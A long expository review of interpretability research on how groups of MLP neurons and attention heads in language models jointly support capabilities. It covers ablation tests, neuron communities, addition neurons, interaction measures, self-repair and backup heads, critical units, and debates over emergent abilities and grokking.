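Each test sets neurons to zero in a chosen set of layers, only at the last token position. A community counts as explaining a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same set of layers.

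| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Required KL |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All MLP neurons except the always-on ones | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All MLP neurons except the community and the always-on ones | At most 0.2 |

The layer necessity test is included because some layers barely affect a given prediction. In such a layer, any group of neurons would look sufficient, even an empty one.

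"Sufficient" here means sufficient with the always-on neurons still running, along with all the attention heads, all the MLP neurons in other layers, and the tested layers' MLP neurons at earlier token positions. A community that passes in layer 18 can therefore replace the rest of that layer's MLP neurons for one prediction, but it could not make the prediction without the other layers. This condition is much weaker than the one Arora and colleagues used for subject–verb agreement, where they ablated all the MLP neurons outside the circuit.

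Each community also has many chances to pass the tests, because Shilov and colleagues tried every unbroken stretch of its list of layers. A community with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8 has six such stretches, and one spread over twelve layers has 78. Some communities will pass by luck, so the results mean little without a baseline.

### Real and shuffled communities

With resolutions pooled, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer on 10.3 percent of the held-out prompts, nearly double the 5.7 percent for the best single resolution. The pooled figure fell to 8.7 percent when one community had to explain at least four layers together, and to 3.3 percent for at least twelve. Communities of 16 neurons or fewer explained at least one layer on 6.7 percent of prompts.

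For the baseline, Shilov and colleagues built communities from a million prompts in a smaller experiment. They took the communities that had explained at least one prompt and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, so that every shuffled community had the same size and layers as a real one. They also repeated the search with other ways of scoring neurons and used the same tests.

| How the communities were formed | Prompts explained |
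|---|---|
| Activation × gradient (the main method) | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the neuron's output vector | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

The real communities explain more than three times as many prompts as the shuffled ones, so the grouping does capture something about which neurons belong together. But the shuffled communities still reach almost 30 percent of the real coverage, probably because a single strong neuron is sometimes enough to pass the tests, whichever neurons it is grouped with. The chance baseline for the 10.3 percent is therefore above zero.

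Clustering neurons by activity alone, without gradients, does no better than shuffling the gradient-based communities. But the shuffled communities still consist of neurons chosen for their influence using the gradient-based score, and only the grouping is wrong. The activity-based searches may therefore fail mainly because they start with the wrong neurons, not because active neurons form bad groups.

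### Six neurons that follow "an"

The article "an" comes before a vowel sound, so after "Diagnostic services play an", Llama predicts "essential" with a probability of 0.75. When Shilov and colleagues removed one community of neurons, the top prediction became "crucial". That community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of those prompts ended in "an".

These prompts show only what the community does when it matters. To measure how often it matters, the researchers drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an" without checking whether the community passed on them, and studied its six neurons in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. Removing the six gave a median KL of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median KL of 0.053. Removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing.

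Removing all the MLP neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones did less damage (a median KL of 3.15) than removing only the six neurons. Some of the remaining neurons must move the prediction further from the original once the six are gone. The damage from removing a group therefore doesn't measure only what that group contributes.

To see how the six neurons work together, Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 possible subsets on 100 prompts where the community had passed. For each subset, they kept its neurons and the always-on neurons, and set the other MLP neurons in the six layers to zero. The table identifies each neuron by its layer.

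| Neurons kept | Mean KL |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 14 alone restores most of the effect, and adding neuron 5 restores nearly all of it. Yet the other five neurons restore almost all of the effect without neuron 14. Removing either neuron 5 or neuron 14 raises the KL by at most 0.01, but removing both raises it by 0.59. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", in which neurons contribute unequally and can partly replace each other. Anyone who ablated these neurons only one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

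By contrast, a single neuron has a large effect in a community that copies names from earlier in the text. In a passage about malware disguised as "Delta.exe", the model predicts "Delta" when the file is mentioned again, but it predicts "location" if the community's seven neurons are removed. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raises the mean KL from 0.05 to 7.37, so ablating neurons one at a time would find it immediately.

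Both communities pass the same tests, but the results are weaker evidence for the copying community's membership list. Any group containing the crucial copying neuron would look necessary, so showing that the whole community is necessary is little evidence that the other six neurons belong in it. The copying community may also depend on induction heads, attention heads that continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Shilov and colleagues did not test this.

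### Twenty-eight neurons for addition

The most detailed account of a neuron group in the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, is in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) started with a capability, answering questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When they took the part of the residual stream that holds the result and copied it from this question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

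To find that part of the residual stream, they trained a small set of directions, called a subspace. The training looked for directions whose contents, when copied from one prompt into another, changed the answer as predicted. They then scored each MLP neuron in layer 18, where the addition takes place, by how much of its output vector lies in the subspace:

score = length of the part inside the subspace / length of the whole vector

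Feucht and colleagues used a 16-dimensional subspace for addition, for which a random vector would score about 0.06. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, and 28 of the layer's 14,336 neurons passed. When they used a separate subspace for each calendar and clock task, 15 neurons passed the same threshold for weekdays, 16 for months and 26 for hours. All but one of these neurons were among the 28 found for addition.

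The table shows accuracy in percent before and after zero ablation, for questions that add at most one full cycle, such as twelve months.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 4.2 |

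Removing 28 neurons lowers the addition score by about 70 points, while removing the other 14,308 in the layer lowers it by about 8. Comparing the 28 with the rest of their layer is a more demanding test than comparing them with 28 random neurons. As in Shilov and colleagues' tests, the rest of the model keeps running, so the 28 are sufficient only within their layer.

The 28 neurons divide into clusters according to how their activations vary with the sum. A neuron with a period of 10 responds alike to 4, 14 and 24, and one with a period of 2 distinguishes odd sums from even ones. The other periods are 5, 20, 50 and 100. Each cluster also writes to its own part of the residual stream, and clustering the neurons' output vectors recovers the same groups. For a period T, the neurons together indicate an angle of

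2π × sum / T

like the hand of a clock with T hours. For 18 + 4 = 22, the hand with period 10 points to 2, and the hand with period 2 points to "even". When Feucht and colleagues removed the two neurons with period 2, probability moved from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

The list of 28 neurons may be incomplete. When only these neurons are kept, most of the errors involve two large numbers, so Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

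The shared neurons also create a problem for methods that compare tasks. Looking for addition neurons by contrasting sums with calendar questions would miss much of the addition mechanism, because calendar questions use it too.

Shilov and colleagues used the 28 neurons to check their attribution score. In layer 18, the 40 neurons with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. For weekdays, the top 40 included 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to that task. The unsupervised search also found an addition community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19. It may be smaller partly because the search keeps only five neurons per layer for any prompt, too few to capture every neuron involved in a single sum.

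### Neurons or learned features

All these methods group individual neurons, but superposition can undermine explanations of single neurons, as Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They present dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, as a promising alternative.

Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons were biased against neurons because they used the entries of an MLP block's output vector as the neurons, although each entry is a sum over all the neurons in the block. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead. They traced circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B with 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", which need "are" and "is". They added units in order of attribution score and tested each circuit for sufficiency and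 necessity on 40 new pairs. Circuits of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output entries that performed similarly, but still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features.

A better attribution score, RelP, closed the remaining gap. It treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given prompt, so that contributions add up correctly after a single backward pass. Where the network multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the gradient. For example, if a neuron multiplies 2 by 3 to get 6, activation times gradient assigns 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. Halving the gradient assigns 3 to each, for the correct total of 6. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons did as well as autoencoder features. In two Gemma 2 models, where Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output entries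 and came close to autoencoder features.

Neurons also require no extra training, unlike autoencoder features, which can also be hard to interpret. One concept may split into several features, or a general feature may stay inactive in cases that a more specific feature has absorbed. Single neurons can also have clear effects. Arora and colleagues scaled one neuron in layer 23 and changed the top answer from the capital to the state on most of their 50 questions.

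But a small circuit may not be interpretable. A circuit of 200 neurons with several functions each would get the same scores as one whose neurons had one function each. Subject–verb agreement may also be an unusually favourable test. Shilov and colleagues speculate that models use small neuron groups for frequent computations that need an exact answer, such as grammatical agreement. Their method left about 90 percent of prompts unexplained. They caution that the search could have missed small neuron groups behind the other predictions, but the result is hardly evidence that neurons are the right unit for everything.

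The addition neurons suggest that researchers don't entirely have to choose between neurons and directions. Feucht and colleagues located these neurons through a learned subspace, and the individual neurons make sense only in relation to it, because no single neuron represents the sum. The neurons show how the model computes the contents of that subspace, which the subspace alone would not. More than half of the 28 neurons, for instance, multiply a number that depends on the month or hour by one that depends on the amount to add. Neurons seem to be good units for finding and ablating a mechanism, while directions that combine several neurons are often better for describing what it represents.

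### What community discovery misses

Shilov and colleagues scored and ablated neurons only at the last token of each prompt. If some neurons process the 2 and the 5 in "2+5=" at those tokens and others add them at the last token, the method can find only the second group. It also covers only one prediction at a time, whereas solving a maths problem or writing a program requires many predictions.

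At each resolution, the Leiden algorithm puts every neuron in exactly one community, as ULCMOD does with its modules. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap between groups, but none of the six divisions can correctly represent a neuron that belongs to more than one group.

The results also depend on the prompts, even though the search needs no list of capabilities. Neurons behind common behaviours appear together more often, so those behaviours are easier to find. Shilov and colleagues added about 500,000 prompts aimed at behaviours they expected small neuron groups to handle, including code, quiz questions and foreign-language grammar.

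A language model sorted 5,281 communities from the γ = 256 run into types of behaviour. Some of its labels may be wrong, but the overall pattern is clear. The last column gives each type's share of the prompts that these communities explained.

| Behaviour | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
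| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Vocabulary of a topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Most communities have small, local effects, such as completing "each other", closing a bracket or making the word "fraction" less likely. Communities at this resolution explained 5.7 percent of all prompts. Retrieval and computation, the type closest to what people usually mean by a capability, accounts for 2.9 percent of those explained prompts, or less than 0.2 percent of all prompts.

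## When neurons work only together or stand in for one another

Removing any one of the six neurons behind Llama's predictions after "an" barely changes those predictions, because the other five can compensate. This is one form of joint effect, which is the first sense of emergence. In the opposite form, several neurons together produce an answer that none could produce alone. Many methods detect only one of these forms.

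### Complementary and interchangeable pairs

Suppose a model scores 0 when it can only guess and 1 when it always answers correctly. Two neurons, A and B, affect the score, and the rest of the model keeps running throughout. The interaction of the two neurons is

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

where v(A), for instance, is the score with A active and B ablated.

In a complementary pair, the model needs both neurons. For example, neuron A might respond to Texas and neuron B to requests for a capital, with later layers producing "Austin" only when both are active. In an interchangeable pair, either neuron is enough. For example, both might respond to Dallas by producing the same signal for Texas.

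| Pair | v(neither) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Interchangeable | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

A positive interaction means the neurons achieve more together than the sum of their separate contributions, and a negative one means their contributions overlap. In the earlier example with two routes to "Austin", neurons A and C have an interaction of 96 − 92 − 91 + 5 = −82 points. Their joint effect was +82 because it compared losses instead of scores, which reverses the sign.

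The formula extends to larger groups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use a general version, which they apply to the effects of ablations. In terms of scores, the interaction of a group S is

sum over all subsets T of S of (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

where |S| is the number of neurons in S. For three neurons this gives

v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

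If the three are interchangeable, each neuron contributes 1 on its own, each pair has an interaction of −1, and the trio has an interaction of +1. These add up to 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the score of the whole group. But a trio in which all three neurons are needed also has an interaction of +1, so beyond pairs, the sign of the interaction doesn't show whether neurons complement or replace each other.

The Shapley value condenses these effects into one number per neuron. Imagine switching on the neurons one by one in a random order and recording how much the score rises when neuron i comes on. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

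φ(i) = average over orders of [v(neurons before i, plus i) − v(neurons before i)]

In the complementary pair, A adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. In the interchangeable pair, these values are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives A a Shapley value of 0.5 in both pairs, so the method detects both but doesn't distinguish them. The values also shrink as the number of substitutes grows. Each of 50 interchangeable neurons would get 0.02, which could leave all of them near the bottom of a ranking.

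The Shapley interaction index does distinguish the pairs, because it averages the interaction between two neurons over different sets of other active neurons. For two of three interchangeable neurons, the interaction is −1 when the third is off and 0 when it is on, so the index is −0.5.

Computing any of these quantities exactly for n neurons requires the scores of all 2ⁿ subsets, which is over a million for twenty neurons. Testing only pairs requires fewer scores, but the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B form about 103 million pairs, and the test would still miss interactions among three neurons. Researchers can estimate Shapley values by sampling random orders of the neurons, but they need another way to choose which interactions to measure.

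### What each method finds

Methods that use gradients need a formula for the score. In this example, the score is A × B for the complementary pair and the smaller of 1 and A + B for the interchangeable pair, with both activations equal to 1. The table shows each method's result for each neuron or, in the last two rows, which neurons it selects.

| Method | Complementary pair | Interchangeable pair |
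|---|---|---|
| Drop when one neuron is ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Score when one neuron is kept | 0 | 1 |
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, scaling both neurons together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average drop over random combinations of ablations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smallest group that is sufficient | A and B | A or B |
| Smallest group that is necessary | A or B | A and B |

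Ablating one neuron at a time finds the complementary pair but misses the interchangeable pair. Activation times gradient also misses it, because when both interchangeable neurons are active, A + B is 2, which is above the ceiling of 1, so both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients finds the interchangeable pair only if the researcher scales both neurons down together, because scaling down just one never takes the sum below 1.

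The last two rows matter most for trained masks. A mask trained to preserve the capability with as few neurons as possible keeps both complementary neurons but only one of two interchangeable neurons, since the second adds to the size penalty without improving the score. Either interchangeable neuron will do, so a search for a sufficient group can return different neurons on different runs, as it did in *ApproxBrain*. A mask trained to destroy the capability by removing as few neurons as possible removes both interchangeable neurons but only one of the complementary ones.

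The double test reveals the omission in the first case, because if the sub-network contains only one of the interchangeable neurons, its complement contains the other and can still do the task. Once a researcher suspects a particular pair, four runs of the model are enough to identify which kind it is. Either kind scores 1 when both neurons are kept and 0 when both are removed. In the two runs that keep only one neuron, an interchangeable pair still scores 1, while a pair that works only together scores 0.

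Clustering by activity easily groups interchangeable neurons, which respond to the same inputs, but it can separate complementary ones. For instance, a model may need both neurons that respond to Texas and neurons that respond to requests for a capital to name the state's capital, but most prompts about Texas don't ask for one.

Parity is an extreme case. Suppose A is active when the first number in a sum is odd and B is active when the second is odd. The sum is odd if exactly one of them is active, so the model needs both to tell odd sums from even ones. Over random pairs of numbers, the correlation between A and B is zero. Comparing their activity on odd and even sums doesn't reveal them either, because each neuron is active on half of the odd sums and half of the even ones. The measure that Lange and colleagues used for similarity of effects is also zero, because A and B push the answer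 in the same direction on half of the sums and in opposite directions on the other half. But ablating either neuron reduces the model's accuracy to chance.

### Units that matter only when all of them are gone

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found extreme cases of interchangeability in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the input 100 times and ranked each model's units by how much their activations changed. They then set units to zero in that order, adding one at a time, until the model's perplexity was at least ten times its original value. This took between 3 and 45 units. Three were enough in six of the models, including one with 72 billion parameters.

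Most of the critical units that Qin and colleagues call neurons belong to the last weight matrix of an MLP block, so they are probably entries of the block's output vector rather than hidden units. The neurons are also too numerous to be hidden units, it seems, because a model with 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons has about 65 parameters per neuron, whereas a hidden unit in a model of that size has thousands of weights.

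In two small Llama models, the researchers tested every subset of the four critical units. The table gives the perplexity after masking.

| Units masked | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

In the 1B model, masking the four units one at a time raises perplexity by a total of 1.6 points, while masking all four together raises it by almost 1.6 million. Perplexity is exponential, which exaggerates the contrast, but even on a logarithmic scale the joint damage is more than 100 times the sum of the separate effects.

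The four units seem much more interchangeable than interdependent, because any one of them is enough to keep the model close to normal. Qin and colleagues explain the collapse partly by a tightly coupled circuit in which each unit depends critically on the others, but removing one unit from such a circuit should break it.

For the larger models, the evidence for a joint effect is weaker. In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the probability of "Paris" as the capital of France was 0.74 with one critical unit masked, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with three. But these results alone don't show whether masking only the third unit would have caused the collapse.

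When Qin and colleagues ranked units by gradient or activation size, masking up to 1,000 of them raised perplexity only modestly in three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters. This fits the analysis of interchangeable pairs. But their own ranking also scores units one at a time, so it could miss a group whose members don't react strongly to noise.

These units are necessary for every capability tested. In the same three models, scores on all seven benchmarks, including maths, coding and factual questions, fell to zero. One benchmark has four options per question, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right, and a score of zero means that the models stopped giving readable answers. Two of the models answered simple questions with rows of backslashes.

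In Qin and colleagues' experiment with scaled activations, setting the seven critical units in Llama 3.3 70B to zero raised perplexity from 5.5 to 3.9 million, but reversing their signs raised it only to 25.8. If the units carried specific information about the text to later layers, reversing their signs should do at least as much harm as setting them to zero. The model apparently needs these activations to be large, and their sign matters much less. Qin and colleagues conclude that the units control core language processing, but this result suggests a more limited role.

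One possible explanation is attention sinks, tokens that attention heads attend to when no other token is relevant. Sinks tend to have a few very large activations, and losing these could disrupt attention throughout the model. Qin and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work. They also argue that the units are not just ones with unusually large activations, because the collapse is the same at three levels of numerical precision. That result rules out rounding errors, but not very large activations, which would be equally large at any precision. A more direct test would be mean ablation, which fixes the units at their average values. If the model still runs normally, the units keep it running without carrying information about the text.

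### Self-repair

Interchangeable neurons can be active at the same time, like the ones in the example. In other cases, later parts of the model change what they do in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that called for a fact.

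They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and later layers' outputs are allowed to change. They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, because ablating a layer should also disrupt later layers that rely on it, but for most layers and prompts the total effect was smaller.

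Two changes in later layers accounted for the difference. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Ablation would therefore make a layer that adds 1.0 to a logit appear to add only about 0.3. The model compensated in this way even though it had been trained without dropout, which other researchers had suspected of causing such compensation.

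Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same effect for single attention heads on general text:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several model families, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

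Part of the effect comes from normalization rather than a learned response. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its length. Ablating a head tends to shorten the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. If the right token's logit is 10 and the ablation scales it up by 2 percent, the logit rises by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

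Some of the remaining repair came from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that had been counteracting the head and did so less after the head was removed. These neurons varied from prompt to prompt. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens studied.

Because of self-repair, the complement's score in a sub-network contrast reflects how the rest of the model behaves after the ablation, which may differ from how it behaves in the intact model. The contrast then understates the group's normal role. Rushing and Nanda argue that this is often tolerable when the goal is only to find the important parts, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misjudged.

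### Finding the backups

Gong and colleagues studied a case where the repair is nearly complete. GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and three attention heads help it write "Mary". The logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 2.57, and removing the three heads reduces this margin by only 0.28. Earlier research had identified eight backup heads that take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

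A perfectly dormant backup is harder to find than an interchangeable neuron that is already active. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone as an irrelevant component. Clustering by activity wouldn't group it with the component it replaces, since the two are not active together.

Their solution is to measure each candidate twice:

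(effect of ablating the candidate after removing the primary group) − (effect of ablating it in the intact model)

In the interchangeable pair, removing A raises the effect of ablating B from 0 to 1. In the complementary pair, removing A lowers it from 1 to 0. The change in effect is therefore the interaction with its sign reversed. When the primary group has several members, this change combines the candidate's interactions with every subset of them, but measuring it still takes only two ablation runs per candidate. The published score compares the sizes of the two effects over the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't require a correct answer.

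This score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads, chosen because removing them did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40 percent, so the growth is specific to the heads that were removed. Some other candidates still ranked above backup heads. The average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that all eight backups came first. The method also needs a primary group to start from, so it can only complete a group found by other means.

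### Backups or permanent opponents

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as switching on when the primary heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the ablated one, so nothing needs to switch on.

The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the logit gap between the right and wrong answers. They changed the activations of these core neurons in steps, on a scale they call the dose. A dose of 1 leaves the activations unchanged, −1 replaces them with those from a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between.

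At each dose, they measured how much other neurons and similar units helped the model reach the right answer. Within the range from −1 to 1, the results roughly followed a straight line:

contribution = own contribution + γ × dose

A neuron with an own contribution of 0 and γ = −2 contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the right answer. An ablation that moves the core to a dose of 0 raises this contribution to 0. The neuron has only stopped counteracting a signal that is no longer there, although the change looks like a repair.

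Of the 81 units tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights, with negative slopes, and 16 passed on the core's signal. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted contributions at two further doses, with a median error of 9 percent of each unit's range. A component that stays inactive until the core fails would probably not follow such a line. But the researchers considered only units whose output weights promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different elsewhere in the model. They also acknowledge that other smooth curves might fit as well as a line does.

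*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence that opposition is part of normal processing. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposing vectors to the residual stream, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. But they found no such pattern in GPT-2, where backup heads were first seen, so correction between adjacent layers can't explain every case of self-repair.

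Ahmad and colleagues also tested their account on GPT-2's name-copying heads. Seven of the ten heads they could test followed the straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Permanent opposition therefore seems to explain much, though perhaps not all, of what looks like backup behaviour.

On either account, ablating a component measures its contribution minus whatever the rest of the model compensates for. The accounts differ on which neurons belong to the capability's group. A backup can do the ablated component's job, so it belongs in any complete list of neurons that can support the capability. A counterweight normally makes the right answer less likely, so removing it alone would improve the score, and a test of necessity would exclude it.

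### Whether a collective ability can be located

The philosopher Havlík (2025) draws a more general conclusion from joint effects, arguing in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that nobody can deduce a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons. In his example, the ability to recognise cats belongs to the whole network, not to any single neuron or layer. Conversely, he argues that knowing a model's abilities gives no analytical way to determine what its neurons do.

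His main reason is that networks are nonlinear and extremely sensitive to small differences. He cites a finding that changing one weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ before training can alter the result as much as starting with new random weights. He compares networks to systems that the philosopher Mark Bedau calls weakly emergent, whose overall behaviour can be derived from their parts only by simulating them.

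The parity example supports part of this argument. Neither neuron's activity alone carries any information about whether the sum is odd, so studying them separately would never reveal what they do together. Ablating either neuron, or both, does reveal it. If simulation is the only way to derive a network's behaviour, researchers can simulate it with and without a chosen group, as a sub-network contrast does, without deducing anything from single neurons.

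The sensitivity that Havlík cites concerns training. It implies that two training runs may put a capability in different neurons, but a finished network can still depend on particular neurons for that capability. The random controls show that finished networks are often insensitive to changes in most of their neurons. The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found, and the one or two that carry over half of a true-or-false verdict, are direct evidence that interventions can locate at least part of a collective ability. Self-repair weakens this evidence but doesn't invalidate it, because repair is usually incomplete, as McGrath and colleagues point out.

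Locating a group still does not explain how its members produce the answer, and a capability that depended slightly on almost every neuron would have no small group to find. Researchers generally have to run a model to learn what its neurons do together, as Havlík says, but the weights provide some information in advance. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which a core neuron writes to the residual stream with the directions that later units read. This predicted fairly well how strongly each unit would respond to the core, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. It did not predict whether the unit would oppose or reinforce the core, which they had to intervene to learn.

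## When a capability appears suddenly with training or scale

The second sense of emergence is an abrupt gain in a capability across a series of networks, which may be checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) or models of increasing size. The neurons behind the capability in one network may not be behind it in the next. To find out whether they are, researchers have to compare ablations in strong and weak models, and how they score the capability can distort the comparison.

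### Ten correct steps

Suppose an answer takes ten steps and is correct only if every step is correct. If the model gets each step right independently with probability p, its accuracy is p¹⁰.

| Accuracy per step (p) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on whole answers | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

As p rises from 0.50 to 0.80, the model still gets almost everything wrong. Between 0.80 and 0.99, it goes from failing most questions to answering most of them correctly, even though the individual steps don't change suddenly.

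Suppose that ablating a group of neurons lowers per-step accuracy p by 0.04. In a strong model, p falls from 0.99 to 0.95 and accuracy on whole answers falls by 0.31. In a weaker model, p falls from 0.80 to 0.76 and accuracy on whole answers falls by only 0.04. The group contributes equally to each step in both models but looks seven times as important in the strong one. The natural logarithm of whole-answer accuracy, however, falls more in the weak model (0.51) than in the strong one (0.41). To test whether a group has gained importance, researchers should therefore measure accuracy per step as well as on whole answers.

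### Whether abrupt gains are real

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage caused by the choice of metric. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) restates their argument with a metric of the form xⁿ, like the one above, measured at only a few points. If a model family comes in only a few sizes, two neighbouring sizes can easily fall on opposite sides of the steep part of the curve.

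Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored models with token edit distance, which counts the wrong tokens in an answer, and the jumps became smooth improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that this metric measures arithmetic poorly. For example, 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. According to the survey, some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation, also still show discontinuities.

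Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. They used several metrics that give partial credit to score three tasks that require written answers, and the jump appeared under every metric.

Du and colleagues criticise two other smooth metrics in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). One is the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, which can rise steadily while the wrong options become just as probable, so the model still can't tell the correct option from the wrong ones. The other is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. With four options and evenly distributed answers, a model that always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average score of 1.5, while one that gives every option 0.25 scores 0.75. The second model's error is half the first's, although neither has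 learned anything about the questions.

Havlík quotes their conclusion that abilities appear when the pre-training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) falls to a certain level, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics. They propose calling an ability emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss don't. This definition makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but it doesn't specify how quickly the ability must appear, so an ability that developed gradually could also qualify.

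*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the sudden appearance of capabilities as contested. The metric probably causes some of the jumps but not all of them. A jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a new group of neurons has formed, so researchers also have to look inside the network.

### Six or eight neurons take over

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) follows neurons through a case of grokking. In grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly but performs at chance on new ones, then much later starts getting the new ones right. The networks in the study had one layer of 1,000 neurons and received 40 inputs, each 1 or −1. The right answer was the product of three of these inputs, and the networks had to learn from 1,000 examples which three to use.

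Merrill and colleagues ranked the neurons by the norm (overall size) of their incoming weights, then looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons that made the same predictions as the whole network. This set shrank by orders of magnitude when the network began to generalize. It ended up with six neurons in three training runs and eight in the other two. Three inputs have eight possible combinations, so eight neurons can detect one each, and the researchers prove that six are also enough. A different design would need only four, but none of the runs produced it.

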